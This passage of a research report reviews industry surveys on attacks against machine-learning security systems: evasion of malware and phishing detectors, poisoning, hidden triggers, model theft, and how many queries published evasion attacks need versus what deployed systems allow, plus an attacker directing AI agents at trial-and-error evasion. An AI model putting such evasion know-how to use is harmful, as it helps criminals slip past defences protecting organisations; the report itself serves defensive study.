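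Investigators will probably settle the question only by finding the attackers' own materials, as Sophos did. A repository containing a surrogate of a commercial detector, along with earlier versions of a file and their scores, would show both intent and method. The repository Sophos describes contained only a test bench for whole products. One case can't establish what other criminals do, but it is consistent with the simple changes on the phishing pages.

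### Cheaper ways in

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that achieves their aim with the fewest resources. Some methods require no knowledge of machine learning. An intruder with a stolen password can often log in as an employee, with no malicious file to disguise. An intruder who gains an administrator's rights may be able to switch off the security software, including the model that classifies programs.

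After the laboratory case, Sophos recommended prompt patching, multi-factor authentication and passkeys, as well as effective endpoint products. Patching closes known software flaws, while multi-factor authentication and passkeys make a stolen password less useful. If an organisation lacks these basic protections, attackers have little reason to study its malware detector.

Attackers who use the easier methods still need some evasion. Phishing is one of the main ways to steal a password, but a phishing page still has to get past a filter. An attacker who wants to disable an endpoint product usually has to run something on the computer while the product is still working. Attackers therefore have some reason to work on evasion at these points, but they only need to get through once, and simple changes may be enough.

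Researchers have rarely measured what a better attack would cost. Apruzzese's group found only three papers on adversarial machine learning that gave a cost in money, and none that counted the attacker's own labour. Most papers measured effort by the number of queries. In the 2021 phishing contest, the winning team was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-placed team submitted first but used almost twice as many queries as the winner. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who wants to steal passwords quickly might reasonably prefer the third-placed team's approach.

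That comparison of effort dates from before AI agents could do much of the work. The agents in the Sophos laboratory were instructed to turn published security research into working tests, and an attacker could in principle give them papers on adversarial samples, or one of the public libraries, instead. Agents would reduce the work involved in calculated attacks, and also in ordinary trial and error, which is what this attacker chose to use them for.

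## Surveys of organisations that build and defend these systems

Investigators seldom find attackers' own files, so several research groups have asked organisations what attacks they have seen and how they protect their models. Most participants built machine-learning systems for purposes other than security, such as for hospitals or banks. Some worked for security companies, but the researchers mostly did not report this group's answers separately.

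### Microsoft's 28 organisations

Microsoft carried out the survey most closely tied to the attack frameworks. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. The researchers chose organisations that had already invested substantially in machine learning, and the sample included no start-ups. The paper does not explain how they found the participants. Ten were cybersecurity companies, the largest group. At each organisation, the researchers interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

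According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. The findings section gives 22 out of 25, excluding three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The larger figure may count those three as lacking tools. The share is almost the same either way (89% or 88%), but it is unclear what participants meant by "the right tools". One organisation might have wanted software to attack its own models, while another might have had no record of the queries it received.

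Each organisation also picked the one attack that would affect it most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model theft | 6 |
| Reconstructing private training data from the model | 4 |
| A hidden trigger built into the model | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial samples | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, so there is a small error somewhere. The ranking may reflect publicity as much as risk. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016, and one financial company mentioned Tay by name.

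Only five of the 28 interviewed said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said that their organisation's main threats were malware and spear-phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person), and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". But an organisation worried about malware and spear-phishing has good reason to ask whether attackers can fool the machine-learning detectors meant to stop them. The interviews covered the models that organisations build, but not the security products they buy.

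When Microsoft released Counterfit, it cited the figure of 25 out of 28 to show why organisations needed such a tool, and VentureBeat repeated the figure in its report. The interviews support a general demand for tools, and Kumar and colleagues had called for automated attack tests that developers could run whenever they changed a model. The interviews support Counterfit in particular less strongly, because the announcement described attacks for evading and stealing models but not for poisoning them, which was the interviewees' most common worry. Microsoft also mentioned that it needed to test its own AI services, which was a better reason for the tool.

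### Five attacks among 139 people

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. They recruited participants from their own contacts and through direct messages in online communities, including one for users of ART, the attack library that Counterfit wraps. Nine people declined after looking at the questionnaire because they knew too little about the topic, had not encountered it or considered it irrelevant to their work. The sample therefore probably contains too many people who take these attacks seriously. But 35 participants were academics without industry experience, who would have had fewer attacks to report.

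Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, answered yes. Their descriptions give a different impression from the percentage:

| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In the third, job applicants spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. So only one of the 139 participants described what looks like deliberate evasion, and the target was not a security product. In one of the poisoning cases, staff who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

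The most relevant reply, which is not among these five, came in answer to a later question about leaks of training data. One participant wrote that users tried different comments to learn what would trigger the company's spam and abuse models, then shared what they had learned. This is trial and error against learned detectors in use, much like the criminal testing that Sophos found. The participant didn't say how often it worked.

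Another participant seems to have worked on a malware detector. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The participant compared this to poisoning but blamed a badly configured filter. Someone less familiar with the system might have reported the problem as an attack.

Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges before naming any attacks. The answers included 52 mentions of data problems, 35 of ordinary security and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Only three of those 21 concerned evasion. Participants then rated specific attacks, including a fictitious one in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. They rated it lower than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it, so a high rating may mean only that the description sounded alarming.

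The most common reason participants gave for considering evasion irrelevant (11 replies) was that an attacker couldn't reach the model's inputs. This may be true of a system that a hospital uses internally, but not of an e-mail filter, which has to examine messages from strangers. The 15 participants from IT security companies rated evasion as more relevant than the others did, but with so few people and several attacks compared, that difference could be due to chance.

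### How much access outsiders have

A second survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked about access, which participants can describe more reliably than attacks. The researchers recruited 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 through LinkedIn, other social media and online communities. Each participant described one AI project and what a third party could do with it. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6%, which assumes a random sample, but the participants were volunteers who worked mostly for European and North American companies.

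Only 4.1% of participants described a system that gave outsiders enough access for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% described one that gave them enough for a black-box attack. A quarter reported that outsiders had no access to the training data, model, inputs or outputs. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer or guesswork.

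Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allowed with the number that published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
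| No answer | 19.1% | – |

The lowest option in the printed questionnaire was "fewer than 10", so the first row may include systems that allow a few queries.

The attacks in most of the papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few systems had a query limit in that range. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows unlimited queries, so this mismatch is less serious than it looks. Grosse and colleagues conclude that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems.

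### What the modules would need

The same figures give a rough idea of how many of these systems would allow enough queries for the attacks that testers can run from a framework or library:

| Attack | Queries | Systems that would allow them |
|---|---|---|
| GAMMA, seeing only the verdict | 30 per file | 29% to 44% |
| MEME, training only | 2,048 in total | 17% to 24% |
| HopSkipJump at its default limits | Up to 50,000 per picture | 17% to 24% |

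The lower figure in each range counts only systems certain to allow enough queries, and the upper figure adds those whose query limit might be high enough. Leaving out participants who gave no answer would raise every figure by about a quarter.

These ranges can make attacks look easier than they would be, because Grosse and colleagues asked how many queries a third party could make during the whole time the model was available. At 30 queries per file, a limit of 100 would let GAMMA disguise only three files.

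It is unclear how many of the systems would work with Counterfit, which expects a score for each possible class. The researchers had planned to ask whether systems withheld these scores, but dropped the question after trial runs because it did not suit every kind of AI system in the survey.

The figures probably understate the access available to Arsenal's simulated intruder, who is already inside the company's network. Participants could describe a component as open to third parties, under access control or not accessible, and the published shares count only components open to third parties. An intruder with a stolen employee account might also reach those under access control.

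The survey's averages are a poor guide to security products, because about 37 of the 271 participants worked in cybersecurity and Grosse and colleagues don't report their answers separately. The researchers also note that malware detectors often keep their features secret. An attacker with a private copy of an antivirus product may therefore learn less from each query, but may also be able to make far more queries than the typical system in the survey allows.

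A company can also add a query limit at any time, so the survey describes only the settings in 2023. Participants who knew more about AI security did not report tighter limits. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or the type of application may determine access instead.

### Newer surveys ask about other things

We found no survey from 2025 or 2026 in which a research body or public agency asked organisations whether attackers had evaded their machine-learning detectors, or how the organisations tested those detectors. One may exist, but recent surveys with similar titles mostly cover other subjects.

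The closest study is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which examines how security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks, use general-purpose language models at 17 organisations. The risks that staff see include hallucination, in which a model invents facts. A language model that misreads an alert could cause a team to miss an attack, but this is a different problem from a malware classifier accepting an altered file and needs a separate test. The paper also notes that earlier studies found little use of machine learning in these centres. Staff blamed unreliable alarms and models that they could not test adequately for high-security environments.

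Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals about attacks on machine learning in general. They recruited some of them at a conference in 2023, three years before publication. Participants with a security education were more likely to be concerned about attacks, but the sample is too small to show how common that concern is in industry.

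The UK government has surveyed many more organisations. According to the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the previous year, and phishing affected 38%. A phishing message that reaches an employee has got past any filter in its way, but these figures don't show whether the filter used a trained model or whether the sender designed the message to fool one.

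The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also commissioned research on AI and security. For the *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, researchers asked businesses which AI technologies they used and how they secured them. A later questionnaire, announced in *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security* (2025), was for companies that sell AI security services or secure-development tools. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports that the number of AI security providers identified in the UK rose from 66 in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 one. Organisations that want to pay for a test therefore seem to have more choice, but these figures don't show how many have bought one or what the tests found.

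"AI attack" can also mean an attack that criminals carry out with AI. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* describes a poll of 500 IT decision-makers by the company Databarracks. A quarter reported an "AI-driven" attack, up from 12% in 2025. A phishing e-mail written by a language model could count as such an attack even if the company that received it had no learned detector. The increase is therefore not evidence that attackers are fooling AI-enabled defences more often.

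The demand for tools that Microsoft reported in 2020 continues. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the improvements to AI security they thought would be most cost-effective. An open collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching materials came first, and standards for rigorous red-teaming came second. These priorities concern AI security in general, so they don't show a demand for adversarial-sample modules in particular.

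### Questions that practitioners can answer

In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack on their AI systems. The answers clustered around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. The simplest explanation is that most participants didn't know how likely they were to notice an attack. A report of no attacks may therefore mean only that the participant missed them, and surveying more people would not solve this.

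Practitioners can give better answers about their own practice. A company can check whether it limits queries, shows scores to outsiders or keeps the files that its detector examined. Researchers surveying security vendors and their customers could also ask whether anyone had tested the detector with altered samples, whether those samples still worked, and which layer of the product stopped them. The answers would show how many organisations had looked for the weakness, but not how often criminals succeed.
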